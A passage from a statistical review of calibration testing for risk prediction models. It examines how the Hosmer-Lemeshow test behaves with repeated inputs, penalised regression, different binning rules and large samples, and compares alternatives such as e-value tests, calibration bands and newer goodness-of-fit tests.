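When combinations of inputs repeated, the mean and variance of the statistic fell steadily as Surjanovic and Loughin added coefficients, and so did the rate at which the test rejected the correct model. The fall was steeper with ten cases per combination than with five. Raising the number of bins to 26, so that G always exceeded d, didn't prevent it. The pattern persisted when they added a little random noise to the inputs, so that combinations no longer repeated exactly, but it faded as the noise grew.

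A rough calculation shows why. Let m be the number of distinct combinations. If an input has nothing to do with the predicted risk, its average still differs from bin to bin by chance, and more so when each bin holds few combinations. About (G − 2)/(m − 2) of its variation then lies between bins, beyond the two restrictions already counted, and its coefficient removes roughly that fraction of a degree of freedom. With d − 2 such coefficients, the expected value of the statistic is about

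$$(G - 2)\left(1 - \frac{d - 2}{m - 2}\right).$$

For ten bins and 25 coefficients, this gives a mean of 7.6 with 500 distinct combinations, 6.1 with 100 and 4.2 with 50. With 50 combinations, the analyst would compare a statistic that averages about 4 with a distribution whose mean is 8.

A test that rejects correct models too seldom also loses power to detect bad ones, because the same high threshold applies to both. Surjanovic and Loughin say that keeping an inadequate model is arguably worse than rejecting an adequate one, particularly when life-and-death decisions depend on the model's probabilities.

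The same thing happens outside logistic regression, even without repeated inputs. Poisson regression models counts, such as the number of drinks a person has in an evening. Surjanovic and colleagues adapted the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to it by changing only the variance in the denominator, and used ten bins and G − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom. With 100 cases, the rate of false rejections fell from about 5 per cent for the smallest models to 0.1 per cent for models with 50 coefficients. With 500 cases, it fell to 3.0 per cent. For 500 cases and 50 coefficients, the rough formula gives the statistic a mean of 7.2. A chi-squared variable scaled down from a mean of 8 to 7.2 would exceed the usual threshold 2.9 per cent of the time, close to the observed 3.0 per cent.

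Their repair, the generalised Hosmer-Lemeshow test, abandons the fixed subtraction. Let S be the list of G gaps between observed and expected totals, each divided by √n. The ordinary statistic divides each squared gap by its own variance and adds up the results. The generalised one uses an estimate Σ of the whole covariance matrix of the gaps, which records how fitting has shrunk each gap and tied it to the others:

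$$X^2_{\text{GHL}} = S^{\top} \Sigma^{+} S,$$

where Σ⁺ is a form of matrix inverse that still works when some of the gaps determine the rest. The degrees of freedom equal the rank of Σ, the number of gaps that can vary independently. For logistic regression this is usually G − 1, one more than in the ordinary test. The intercept still removes a whole degree. But where fitting only shrinks a combination of gaps, the matrix rescales that combination to its proper variance, so it counts in full.

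In the logistic simulations, the generalised statistic's mean stayed close to 9 and its variance close to 18, the values for a chi-squared variable with nine degrees of freedom. In nine settings with correct Poisson models and 100 cases, the generalised test's false rejection rate stayed between 4.1 and 5.9 per cent, while the rate for a simple version, transferred directly from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, fell outside that range in three. On data about the drinking of 89 people, the simple version gave somewhat larger p-values than the generalised test for the published model, as expected with many coefficients and few cases, but neither test rejected the model.

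The generalised test must estimate every covariance between bins, and it can reject correct models too often when the model is very complex and the sample is moderate. For samples of a few hundred, Surjanovic and Loughin advise first comparing n with m to check for repetition. They regard an average of five or more cases per combination as considerable clustering.

### Penalised regression

In all these cases, changing the reference distribution or rescaling the gaps is enough, because the gaps still average zero when the model is correct. Penalised regression removes that property. In its ridge form, the analyst chooses the coefficients to maximise

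$$\log L(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j} \beta_j^2,$$

where L is the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes and the sum leaves out the intercept. The penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This steadies the estimates when a model has many inputs or closely related ones, and a larger λ shrinks them more. Analysts usually pick λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model repeatedly to part of the data and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

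Shrinking the coefficients pulls the predictions towards the average. Low risks come out too high and high risks too low, so the bottom bins tend to have fewer outcomes than expected and the top bins more. Ebrahim (2026), in *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, shows that the statistic then follows a non-central distribution, in which the differences between observed and expected counts have non-zero means. Moore and Spruill's theory doesn't cover this case, and no fixed number of degrees of freedom can correct for it, because the sizes of these means depend on the penalty and the data.

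He simulated two designs in which the log odds really were a weighted sum of the inputs. One had 500 cases and five independent inputs, the other 400 cases and 100 correlated inputs. At six penalties, three in each design, the uncorrected test rejected these models between 92 and 100 per cent of the time. It did worst where the penalty was most useful. In the larger design, the penalty that gave the most accurate probabilities cut their average error by 28 per cent compared with no penalty, from 0.186 to 0.133. Over the same range, the rejection rate rose from 18 to 99 per cent. (The starting rate of 18 per cent is already too high because, with one input for every four cases, ordinary unpenalised fitting is itself biased.)

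The rejected models had the right form, but their shrunken predictions were miscalibrated, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test correctly detected this. The rejections do not show that a model has the wrong inputs or the wrong shape. Without a penalty, and with few coefficients relative to the number of cases, the hypotheses that the model is calibrated and that it has the right form coincide in large samples, so analysts seldom have to distinguish them. Ebrahim separates them explicitly and designs his correction to test the form of the model.

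The correction estimates the displacement that the penalty causes in each bin and subtracts it from the gap. The corrected statistic then approximately follows the reference distribution for unpenalised fitting. This approximation is too rough at the penalties that cross-validation selects, so he obtains the p-value by generating new outcomes from the model and refitting it many times. In the six settings where the uncorrected test had rejected at least 92 per cent of the time, the corrected test rejected between 4.4 and 7.1 per cent of the time. In the smaller design, its power was on average about 2.5 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary test on an unpenalised fit.

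Ebrahim's application is a ridge model that diagnoses glaucoma from 62 measurements of the optic nerve head in 196 eyes, half of them healthy. The measurements are strongly correlated, with one pair at 0.996, and ordinary logistic regression has no solution. The ridge model separates the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.905. Ebrahim tested it at four penalties, including 19.9 and 295.3, which cross-validation suggested under two different rules. The table shows some of the p-values.

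| Penalty λ | Uncorrected, 10 bins | Corrected, 5 bins | Corrected, 10 bins | Corrected, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9 | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.140 |
| 147.7 | below 0.00001 | 0.032 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| 295.3 | below 0.00001 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.172 |
| 590.6 | below 0.00001 | 0.294 | 0.276 | 0.678 |

Five of the twelve corrected p-values are below 0.05, which is modest evidence against the form of the model. Most of the original misfit came from the penalty. In nine of the ten bins the predictions were too close to the middle, and the predicted log odds had to be multiplied by 2.43 to match the outcomes in these data. On a second set of 170 eyes, measured with the same kind of instrument, the corrected test gave no evidence of misfit at any setting, and the smallest p-value was 0.22.

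The uncorrected p-values in the table come from a reference distribution that already allows for the number of coefficients. With ten bins and a penalty of 295.3, its mean is 4.84 rather than the textbook 8, so the fit absorbs more than five degrees of freedom instead of two. Even with G − 2 degrees of freedom, the test rejected in eleven of the twelve combinations of penalty and number of bins. Using too many degrees of freedom made rejection less likely, while the shrinkage made it more likely.

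On held-out data both errors disappear, because the fitting method no longer affects the reference distribution. The test has G degrees of freedom whether the model is a ridge regression, a random forest or a neural network. A rejection then means that the predictions are miscalibrated for those cases, whatever the reason. If the only problem with a ridge model is that its predicted risks vary too little, stretching the predicted log odds may be enough to correct it.

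## How the choice of bins changes the result

The analyst has to choose where to cut the sorted predictions into bins. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test compares only the total observed and expected counts in each bin, so errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin but add to the test statistic if they fall in different ones.

### How errors cancel within a bin

Suppose a bin holds 200 held-out cases, 100 with a predicted probability of 0.2 and 100 with 0.4, and the true probability is 0.3 for all of them. Every prediction is off by 0.1, but the expected count is 20 + 40 = 60, and on average 60 cases have the outcome, so the bin shows no misfit. Collecting more data wouldn't reveal the errors, because they cancel in a bin of any size with the same mix of predictions.

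Splitting a bin can reveal errors that cancel within it. Suppose a bin holds 100 cases with a predicted probability of 0.2 and 100 with a predicted probability of 0.4, and 30 cases in each half have the outcome. The whole bin contributes nothing to the statistic, because the 60 observed outcomes equal the 60 expected. If the bin is split, the lower half has 10 more outcomes than expected and contributes 10²/(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25. The upper half has 10 fewer and contributes 10²/(100 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 4.17. The total of 10.4 has a p-value of 0.005 with two degrees of freedom.

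More generally, let π_i be the frequency with which the outcome really occurs among cases that share case i's prediction. The average gap in bin g is then

$$E[O_g - E_g] = \sum_{i \in g} (\pi_i - p_i),$$

and the test has essentially no power against miscalibration that leaves this sum at zero in every bin.

In the birth-weight table, the predictions for bins 3 and 4 were wrong in opposite directions, and the two bins together added 6.3 to the statistic. Merged into a single bin of 38 births, they add only 0.04 because the errors nearly cancel. Merging them removes noise if the errors were due to chance, but otherwise hides a real misfit.

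Many narrow bins would prevent most cancellation but make smooth errors harder to detect, because each extra bin adds a degree of freedom and raises the threshold for rejection. On held-out data, an error must raise the average statistic by about 13 for a five-bin test to detect it 80 per cent of the time, and by about 21 for a 20-bin test. If five bins already capture the error in full, the 20-bin test needs about 60 per cent more cases to detect it as often.

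The best number of bins depends on the shape of the error, which the analyst doesn't know. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *T-Cal* that this number increases with how much the error oscillates along the probability scale. They also prove that no test can reliably detect the error from a finite dataset if the error curve is assumed only to be continuous and may be arbitrarily jagged. Their test bins the predictions at several scales and rejects calibration if the error at any scale is too large.

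### Where software puts the edges

Two analysts who both choose ten equally filled bins can still get different results. Hosmer and colleagues fitted their smaller birth-weight model in six statistics packages. To rule out tied predictions, they first added a random number between 0 and 1 to each mother's age and weight, which barely changed the fitted model. All six packages gave the same coefficients and used eight degrees of freedom, but the statistic ranged from 11.83 in SAS to 18.11 in BMDP, and the p-value from 0.159 to 0.020. Only the BMDP result led to rejecting the model at the 5 per cent level.

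The packages differed only in how they chose the cutpoints.

Moving one birth to another bin can change the result substantially. In the larger model's table, the highest prediction in bin 3 is about 0.20. If the birth with that prediction was one of the six low-weight births in the bin, and a different rule placed it in bin 4, the gap in bin 3 would shrink from 2.83 to 2.03, and the gap in bin 4 from −3.30 to −2.50. The statistic would fall from 9.65 to about 6.8, and the p-value would rise from 0.29 to 0.56.

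### Tied predictions

The problem is worse when predictions are tied. If a bin edge falls among cases with the same prediction, a program that fills every bin to an exact size has to split those cases between bins. Sorting by prediction doesn't determine which case goes in which bin, so the program may assign them in the order they appear in the file.

Bertolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2000), in *One model, several results*, ran the test on data from 1,393 intensive-care patients, changing only the order of the patients and trying every possible arrangement. They obtained about a million different p-values, ranging from 0.01 to 0.95.

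The order of cases in a file can make perfectly calibrated predictions fail the test when a bin edge separates cases with the same prediction. Suppose 6,000 cases fill ten bins of 600, and an edge falls in the middle of a block of 300 cases that all have p = 0.2. Sixty of the 300 have the outcome, exactly as predicted, so about 30 should fall on each side of the edge. But if the file lists the cases without the outcome first, all 60 go into the upper bin. If both bins have a mean prediction of about 0.2 and otherwise match their expected counts, each is now off by 30 and contributes 30²/(600 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 9.4 to the test statistic. Together they contribute 18.8, which exceeds the threshold of 18.3 for ten degrees of freedom.

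The rules that Stata and SAS use for ties make the order of the file irrelevant, but the two programs can still put a whole block of tied observations on different sides of a bin edge.

### Eighty binnings of the same predictions

Henzi and colleagues examined these choices together, using a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan in 2005, 22 per cent of whom defaulted. They split the data at random into an estimation set of 12,000 people, a recalibration set of 12,000 and a validation set of 6,000. They fitted a logistic regression to the estimation set, with 23 inputs including credit limit, age, education and six months of payment history, and ran all their tests on the validation set.

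They binned the validation set in 80 ways, using five rules with every number of bins from 5 to 20. All 80 p-values for the logistic model were close to zero, so the choice of bins made no difference. The same was true after they refitted the model to the first two sets combined.

They then used the recalibration set to correct the predictions by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Wherever the observed frequency falls as the prediction rises, the method pools neighbouring cases into a block and gives the block its average frequency. The resulting curve is a series of steps, and all predictions on the same step become identical, so ties are common after recalibration. Models based on decision trees also produce ties. According to *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026), the remaining average calibration error goes to zero as the recalibration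 sample grows. With 12,000 cases some error is likely to remain, but it should be much smaller than before.

A single staircase is sensitive to chance, so Henzi and colleagues also tried a smoother version, called bagging. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from the recalibration set, fitted a staircase to each, and averaged the results.

The table gives the range of p-values for each rule, with the number of rejections at the 5 per cent level out of 16.

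| Rule | Isotonic: p-values | Rejections | Bagged: p-values | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, from the lowest to the highest prediction | 0.00 to 0.77 | 5 | 0.00 to 0.37 | 7 |
| Equal frequency, predictions on an edge go to the lower bin | 0.15 to 0.86 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.42 | 3 |
| Equal frequency, predictions on an edge go to the upper bin | 0.28 to 0.91 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0 |
| Exactly equal bins, ties sorted with non-defaulters first | 0.01 to 0.38 | 3 | 0.01 to 0.42 | 2 |
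| Exactly equal bins, ties sorted with defaulters first | 0.00 to 0.00 | 16 | 0.00 to 0.26 | 15 |

For the isotonic predictions, the p-value ranges from essentially 0 to 0.91, depending on the binning. With equal-width bins, changing from 11 to 12 bins lowers the p-value from 0.77 to 0.02. With 12 equal-frequency bins, the p-value is 0.15 if predictions on a bin edge go to the lower bin and 0.91 if they go to the upper one.

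Henzi and colleagues write that about half of the tests reject calibration, but in their detailed results only 24 of 80 do for the isotonic predictions and 27 of 80 for the bagged ones (or 28, if a p-value printed as 0.05 was slightly below it). Most of these rejections come from the last rule in the table. They count all five rules as natural choices, but the last two use the outcomes to decide which bin a tied case belongs in. This can create gaps even when the predictions are perfectly calibrated, as in the example above. Those two rules are better understood as showing the most extreme results an unlucky file order could produce. Without those rules, five of 48 tests reject calibration for the isotonic predictions and ten of 48 for the bagged ones, though the p-values for the isotonic predictions still cover almost the same range.

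Even when a classifier is calibrated, binnings that pool the cases differently will give different p-values. The p-value from any one valid binning is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst who fixes the rule and the number of bins in advance, and tests at the 5 per cent level, still rejects a calibrated classifier only about 5 per cent of the time. That rate no longer holds if the analyst tries several binnings and reports the most convenient result.

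Someone who wants the model to pass will look for a high p-value. *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Yang and Yang, 2025) uses the term "reverse p-hacking" for validating a model, deliberately or not, with a test that has little power to reject it. Searching for favourable bins would have much the same effect, and readers could hardly detect it because papers seldom describe the bins beyond "deciles of risk".

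Reliability diagrams, which plot the observed frequency in each bin against the mean prediction, have the same problem. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) warns that different bins can make them look drastically different.

### Betting against the forecast

Henzi and colleagues propose a test without bins, called eHL, which replaces the p-value with an e-value. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case it can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise those occasions alone would push its average above 1. Rejecting calibration when the e-value is 20 or more therefore keeps the rate of false rejections at or below 5 per cent, whatever the sample size. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a valid, though cautious, p-value.

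*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains the idea as a bet between a forecaster and a sceptic. The sceptic pays one dollar and receives an amount that depends on the outcome. The forecaster should accept the bet if the average payout under the forecast is no more than a dollar. If the sceptic still ends up with a lot of money, that is evidence against the forecast.

For a single case with predicted probability p, let q be the probability that the sceptic considers more accurate. The bet multiplies the sceptic's money by

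$$E_q = \begin{cases} q/p & \text{if the outcome occurs,} \\ (1-q)/(1-p) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

If p is correct, the average factor is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1, so the bet is fair whatever q the sceptic picks. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the sceptic's money grows by half if the person defaults and shrinks by an eighth if not. The sceptic stakes everything again on each new case, so the final e-value is the product of these factors.

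This bet can detect the errors that were missed in the bin at the start of this section, where the predictions were 0.2 and 0.4 but the true probability was always 0.3. A sceptic who bets on q = 0.3 every time typically gains about 2.8 per cent on each case with p = 0.2 and 2.2 per cent on each case with p = 0.4. After 120 such cases, half of each kind, the sceptic's money has typically grown twentyfold. The errors don't cancel, because the sceptic bets on the event when p = 0.2 and against it when p = 0.4.

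Of course, a real sceptic doesn't know the truth and has to estimate q without looking at the outcomes on which the bets depend. The practical version of eHL works as follows:

1. Split the validation data at random into two halves.
2. Fit an isotonic regression of outcomes on predictions to the first half.
3. Use the fitted curve to supply q for each case in the second half, and multiply the factors together.
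4. Repeat with many random splits and average the products. The average of several e-values is still an e-value.

In step 3, Henzi and colleagues add half a default and half a non-default to every block. Otherwise, a block with no defaults would have a fitted frequency of 0, and the sceptic would lose all their money if a single default occurred in that block in the second half.

They also describe an ideal version, which learns from the cases one at a time and averages over every order in which they could arrive. They prove that, given enough data, it detects essentially any deviation from calibration. Curves that never decrease are enough for this because, whenever predictions are miscalibrated, some non-decreasing curve fits the outcomes better than the predictions do. The ideal version is impossible to compute in practice, since even 20 cases have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the guarantee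 does not extend to the practical version.

In simulations, Henzi and colleagues compared the practical version of eHL with the original test, using ten equally filled bins and between 1,024 and 8,192 validation cases. When the predictions were calibrated, the original test rejected them 4.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time and eHL at most 1 per cent, a low rate that is normal for tests based on e-values. When the true relation was curved but the model was linear, eHL detected the misfit less often than the original test. With more than 2,000 cases, though, eHL reliably detected curvature that Hosmer and colleagues had classed as slight.

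A version of eHL given the true probabilities had about as much power as the original test, so eHL loses power mainly because it must estimate good bets from half the data. Henzi and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because analysts often apply the original test to datasets so large that it rejects even well-calibrated models. In a small study, though, the loss could matter a good deal. The comparison also favours the original test, because the misfit was smooth curvature, which ten bins detect well.

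For the Taiwanese data, the logistic model had an e-value of 7 × 10²⁸, so it was clearly miscalibrated. The isotonic predictions had an e-value of 20.04, just enough to reject calibration. The bagged predictions had an e-value of 6.14, equivalent to a p-value of 0.16.

These values still depend on the random splits. Henzi and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times with different random numbers, averaging over 10,000 splits each time. For the isotonic predictions, nearly all the e-values fell between 16 and 27, equivalent to p-values between 0.04 and 0.06. This range is far narrower than 0 to 0.91, but another run could still have put the same predictions on the other side of the threshold. For the bagged predictions, the e-values stayed between about 4 and 8. With only 100 splits per run, however, 17 of the 500 runs rejected the bagged predictions, so using fewer splits saves computing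 time but makes the result less stable.

E-values also make it easier to add data later. If a bank tests the same model on a second, independent group of customers, it can multiply the two e-values to combine the evidence.

Splitting the data can also address the problem of choosing bins. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe a test, BAGofT, that searches one part of the data for the grouping that best reveals a misfit, then computes a chi-squared statistic for that grouping on the other part. Because the search doesn't use the second part, it can't inflate the rate of false rejections.

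### Bands around the calibration curve

Both the original test and eHL reduce the comparison to one number. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates the calibration curve, which gives the true frequency of the outcome for each predicted probability. For a calibrated model, the curve is the diagonal. The paper constructs a band that contains the whole curve with at least 95 per cent confidence, assuming only that the curve never decreases. Wherever the diagonal lies outside the band, there is evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

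The band doesn't depend on a choice of bins because it uses every run of consecutive cases in the sorted list. Consider a run that starts at a prediction of 0.05. If the curve never decreases, the true frequency for every case in the run is at least as high as the frequency at 0.05. So if the run contains few outcomes, the frequency at 0.05 can't be high, and an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit for it. By the same reasoning, the run gives a lower limit for the frequency at its far end. The band at each point is set by the tightest limits from any run.

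Using so many runs makes each limit less precise. N distinct predictions give N² + N limits, and for all of them to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/(N² + N), or about 5 in 100 million for 1,000 distinct predictions. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the band needs at least 5,000 cases to be reasonably narrow. The band is also conservative, covering the true frequency more than 99.8 per cent of the time in simulations with non-decreasing curves.

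The calibration band was tested on three models that predict low birth weight, using records of 3.9 million births in the United States in 2017, with a million births kept for validation. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected all three models with p-values near zero. But for the first model, which sorted the length of pregnancy into four categories, the band contained the diagonal everywhere. Among babies with a predicted risk of 5 per cent, the band put the true frequency between 4.6 and 6.7 per cent. A non-significant Hosmer-Lemeshow test gives no such limit on how wrong the predictions could be.

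The other two models failed, and the bands showed where. The third was miscalibrated for predictions below 10 per cent, probably the most important range for doctors. The second, which treated the length of pregnancy as a continuous number, was miscalibrated above 20 per cent and for very small predictions. Between 0.1 and 2.7 per cent, the band's upper limit fell below its lower limit. This is impossible if the curve never decreases, as the band assumes, so the assumption was wrong for this model. Dimitriadis and colleagues advise caution in reading the rest of the band.

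## Sample size and the power to detect miscalibration

In the study by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected even the model whose calibration band contained the diagonal everywhere. The test detects errors too small to affect any decision when the sample has a million cases, but it can miss errors that matter when the sample has only a few hundred.

### How the statistic grows with the sample

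Suppose the true frequency of the outcome in bin g differs from the mean prediction by d_g. The gap between observed and expected counts then averages n_g d_g, which grows in proportion to the number of cases, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. Dividing one by the other gives a standardised gap whose mean is no longer zero and keeps growing. The sum of the squares of such gaps approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which has the usual degrees of freedom and a second parameter, the noncentrality λ:

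$$\lambda = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g\, d_g^2}{\bar{p}_g(1-\bar{p}_g)}$$

On average, the errors raise the statistic by λ. If the errors stay the same and the sample doubles, λ doubles too.

Take a model that predicts about 0.30 for everyone when the true probability is 0.31. Each case adds 0.01²/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.00048 to λ. With held-out data, ten bins and a 5 per cent level, this gives:

| Cases | λ | Chance of rejection |
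|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 47.6 | over 99.9% |

The test needs about 34,000 cases to detect this error 80 per cent of the time. A test that compares only the total number of outcomes with the expected total has the same λ but one degree of freedom instead of ten, so it would detect the error 59 per cent of the time with 10,000 cases.

The size of λ also depends on where the error occurs. A one-percentage-point error at p = 0.02 adds more than ten times as much to λ per case as the same error at p = 0.3, because rare outcomes vary less by chance. This is partly appropriate, since a risk of 0.03 is 50% higher than a risk of 0.02.

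*Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (Kramer and Zimmerman, 2007) shows this effect in models of hospital mortality. Each simulated patient had a probability of death based on 23 risk variables, and the simulation produced 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes. When the predictions were correct, the size of the dataset made no difference to the test. When observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by 0.4 per cent, the test rejected 10 per cent of the models with 5,000 patients, 34 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 50,000. The formula implies a slower rise, from 10 per cent to only about 16 per cent when the sample doubles and the error stays fixed. The simulated deviation may therefore have varied somewhat between the sizes, but rejections clearly rose with sample size. The smaller sizes were typical of the data used for earlier intensive-care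 models and the largest was typical of newer ones, so a model could fail the test simply because hospitals had begun to collect more data.

### More bins for larger samples

One way to keep the test's power from rising with the sample size n is to increase the number of bins, G. When G is large, a chi-squared variable with G − 2 degrees of freedom is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(2(G − 2)), so the power depends mainly on the noncentrality parameter λ divided by this standard deviation. Since λ grows in proportion to n, the ratio stays constant if G − 2 grows in proportion to n². If ten bins are used for 1,000 cases, the formula is G = 2 + 8(n/1000)².

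Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow proposed a rule of this kind in 2013 for samples between 1,000 and 25,000. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, state it as

$$G = \max\left\{10,\ \min\left(\frac{n_1}{2},\ \frac{n-n_1}{2},\ 2 + 8\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2\right)\right\},$$

where n₁ is the number of cases with the outcome. The first two terms in the inner bracket ensure that the bins hold, on average, at least two cases with the outcome and two without. With 20,000 cases and a common outcome, the rule asks for 3,202 bins of about six cases each. The one-point error then has λ = 9.5, but the standard deviation is 80, so the statistic rises by 0.12 standard deviations, the same as with 1,000 cases and ten bins.

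Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, object that the method performs poorly for some models and doesn't work above 25,000 cases. It has a limit because the quadratic term grows so quickly. At 50,000 cases it would require 20,002 bins, or about two and a half cases per bin, which is close to the sparse data that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test was invented to avoid.

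Sparseness can raise the false rejection rate well below that limit. Ebrahim and colleagues applied the rule to correct models, still using the chi-squared distribution with G − 2 degrees of freedom. For a model that separated the classes strongly, with an AUC of 0.93, the false rejection rate was 7.9 per cent with 10,000 cases and 11.7 per cent with 20,000. For a model with more moderate predictions, it was 4.1 per cent with 20,000. The rate rises because the variance of each term depends on p, which also undermines Pearson's test on single cases. Using a normal distribution instead, with a mean and variance calculated for the bins at hand, kept the rate between 4.9 and 6.2 per cent.

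The rule also does not keep the power constant for some kinds of error. When the true probabilities approached 1 faster than a logistic curve can, the test's power fell from 45 per cent with 2,000 cases to 6 per cent with 20,000, after adjustment for differences in false rejections.

In data from the SUPPORT study of seriously ill hospital patients, the test's result depended heavily on the number of bins. Ebrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with ten inputs to predict death in hospital for 8,873 patients. With ten bins, the p-value was 0.000004. With the 631 bins of 14 patients required by the rule of Paul and colleagues, it was 0.78. With bins of about 25 patients, which Ebrahim and colleagues prefer, it was 0.02. They conclude that the rule hid a clear misfit. But the rule is meant to overlook errors that a sample of 1,000 would seldom reveal, so the high p-value doesn't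 necessarily mean that the rule failed. Whether the misfit matters depends on how far the predicted risks are from the true ones, which the p-values don't measure.

### Testing against a tolerated error

Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020) change the null hypothesis instead. No model is perfectly calibrated, they argue, so a large enough sample will reject any model for discrepancies of no practical importance. They standardise the noncentrality so that it no longer depends on the sample size. Dividing λ by n does this:

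$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{\lambda}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g\, d_g^2}{\bar{p}_g(1-\bar{p}_g)}$$

The quantity ε² is the average squared error of the bins, with each squared error divided by the variance of a single outcome. The analyst chooses the largest ε to tolerate, ε₀, and tests whether the true ε exceeds it. The test uses the same statistic and bins as before, but the reference distribution is now a noncentral chi-squared whose noncentrality parameter is λ₀ = nε₀². Setting ε₀ to zero gives the ordinary test.

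Suppose the analyst tolerates a calibration error of one percentage point at p = 0.3. With 1,000 held-out cases and ten bins, the threshold for rejection rises only from 18.3 to about 19.2. With 100,000 cases it rises to about 83. A uniform error of two points would give an average statistic of about 200 in the larger sample, so the test would still reject the model.

ε₀ is hard to choose because ε isn't on a scale that doctors use and it averages over the bins. An error of 3.2 points in one bin out of ten counts the same as an error of one point in every bin, if the predictions are similar. The method also doesn't help with small samples, where the tolerance barely changes the threshold and the power is already low. To show that the error is tolerable, the analyst would need an upper confidence limit for ε below ε₀.

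Ebrahim tried the modification on samples of up to 5,000, in the thesis that included the pilot simulation of Pearson's test, and found that it had hardly any effect. With 5,000 cases and a slightly curved relation, the modified test detected the misfit 17.0 per cent of the time, against 17.2 per cent for the ordinary test. The tolerance in the software must have been very small for samples of this size.

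Ebrahim also examined a resampling method that Lai and Liu proposed in 2018. The method draws many samples of a standard size, usually 500 to 1,000, from a large dataset and runs the ordinary test on each. The share of rejections estimates the test's power in a study of that size, and the analyst rejects the model with that probability. In Ebrahim's simulations, the method rejected correct models about 11 per cent of the time at most sample sizes, probably because chance gaps in the original data act as real errors in the resamples. For a correct model with ten bins, the statistic averages 8, so resamples a fifth as large as the original dataset, like most of Ebrahim's, have a λ of about 1.6, which is enough to produce a rejection rate of 11 per cent. Lai and Liu designed the method for very large datasets, where the resamples are a much smaller fraction of the data and this problem should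 nearly vanish.

### More sensitive tests

None of these repairs helps a small study. In the 1997 simulations by Hosmer and colleagues, Ĉ usually failed to detect a wrongly shaped probability curve even with 500 cases. In July 2026, Ebrahim and El-Kotory published a benchmark that compares more than twenty alternatives in a similar framework, using samples of 200 to 5,000 cases and 10,000 replications per scenario. To measure false rejections, they fitted correct models to inputs with five distributions: two uniform, one normal, one strongly skewed, and a combination of three inputs. To measure power, they fitted models that left out either a squared term or an interaction between two inputs, and made each omitted effect slight in one version and pronounced in another.

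They recommend five tests:

- McCullagh's test takes Pearson's statistic for single cases, subtracts the mean it should have given the fitted coefficients, and divides by the matching standard deviation.
- The Osius-Rojek test does the same with a simpler mean, the number of cases minus the number of coefficients, and estimates the variance with an auxiliary regression.
- The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test averages the differences between outcomes and predictions over cases with similar inputs, and checks whether these local averages stray from zero.
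- The Stute-Zhu test sorts the cases by predicted risk, keeps a running total of the differences, and compares its drift with the drift in outcomes simulated from the model.
- The GiViTI test fits a flexible curve of outcomes against predicted log odds and tests whether it differs from the diagonal. It also draws a confidence belt around the curve.

Ebrahim's thesis gives many of the rates. The table's false rejection rates for the Hosmer-Lemeshow, Osius-Rojek and Stute-Zhu tests are for 1,000 cases with one widely spread input. The le Cessie-van Houwelingen rate is for 2,000 such cases, and the GiViTI rate is for 1,000 cases with three inputs.

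| Test | Rejects a correct model | Detects slight curvature, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, ten bins | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| McCullagh | about 5% | 20.0% |
| Osius-Rojek | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| le Cessie-van Houwelingen | 7.8% | among the highest |
| Stute-Zhu | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GiViTI | 4.8% | 16.3% |

All five tests have more power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, but none detects the curvature reliably. With 5,000 cases, McCullagh's test detected it 34 per cent of the time and the Osius-Rojek test 23 per cent. The Osius-Rojek test also rejected correct models 7 to 10 per cent of the time in the sparsest designs with 200 cases, where extra power would help most.

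For the "slight" curvature, the true log odds were −1.138 + 1.257x + 0.035x², with x spread evenly between −3 and 3. The curvature is indeed slight, since the best-fitting straight line gets no probability wrong by more than about 1.2 percentage points. By the formula for λ, this misfit raises the statistic by about n/2000, nearly the same as the one-point error at p = 0.3. Under the noncentral distribution, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test should detect it 9 per cent of the time with 2,000 cases and 15 per cent with 5,000, reasonably close to the simulated 10.8 and 17.2. Few users would need to know about an error this small. When the curvature was pronounced, the test detected it 99.8 per cent of the time with 2,000 cases.

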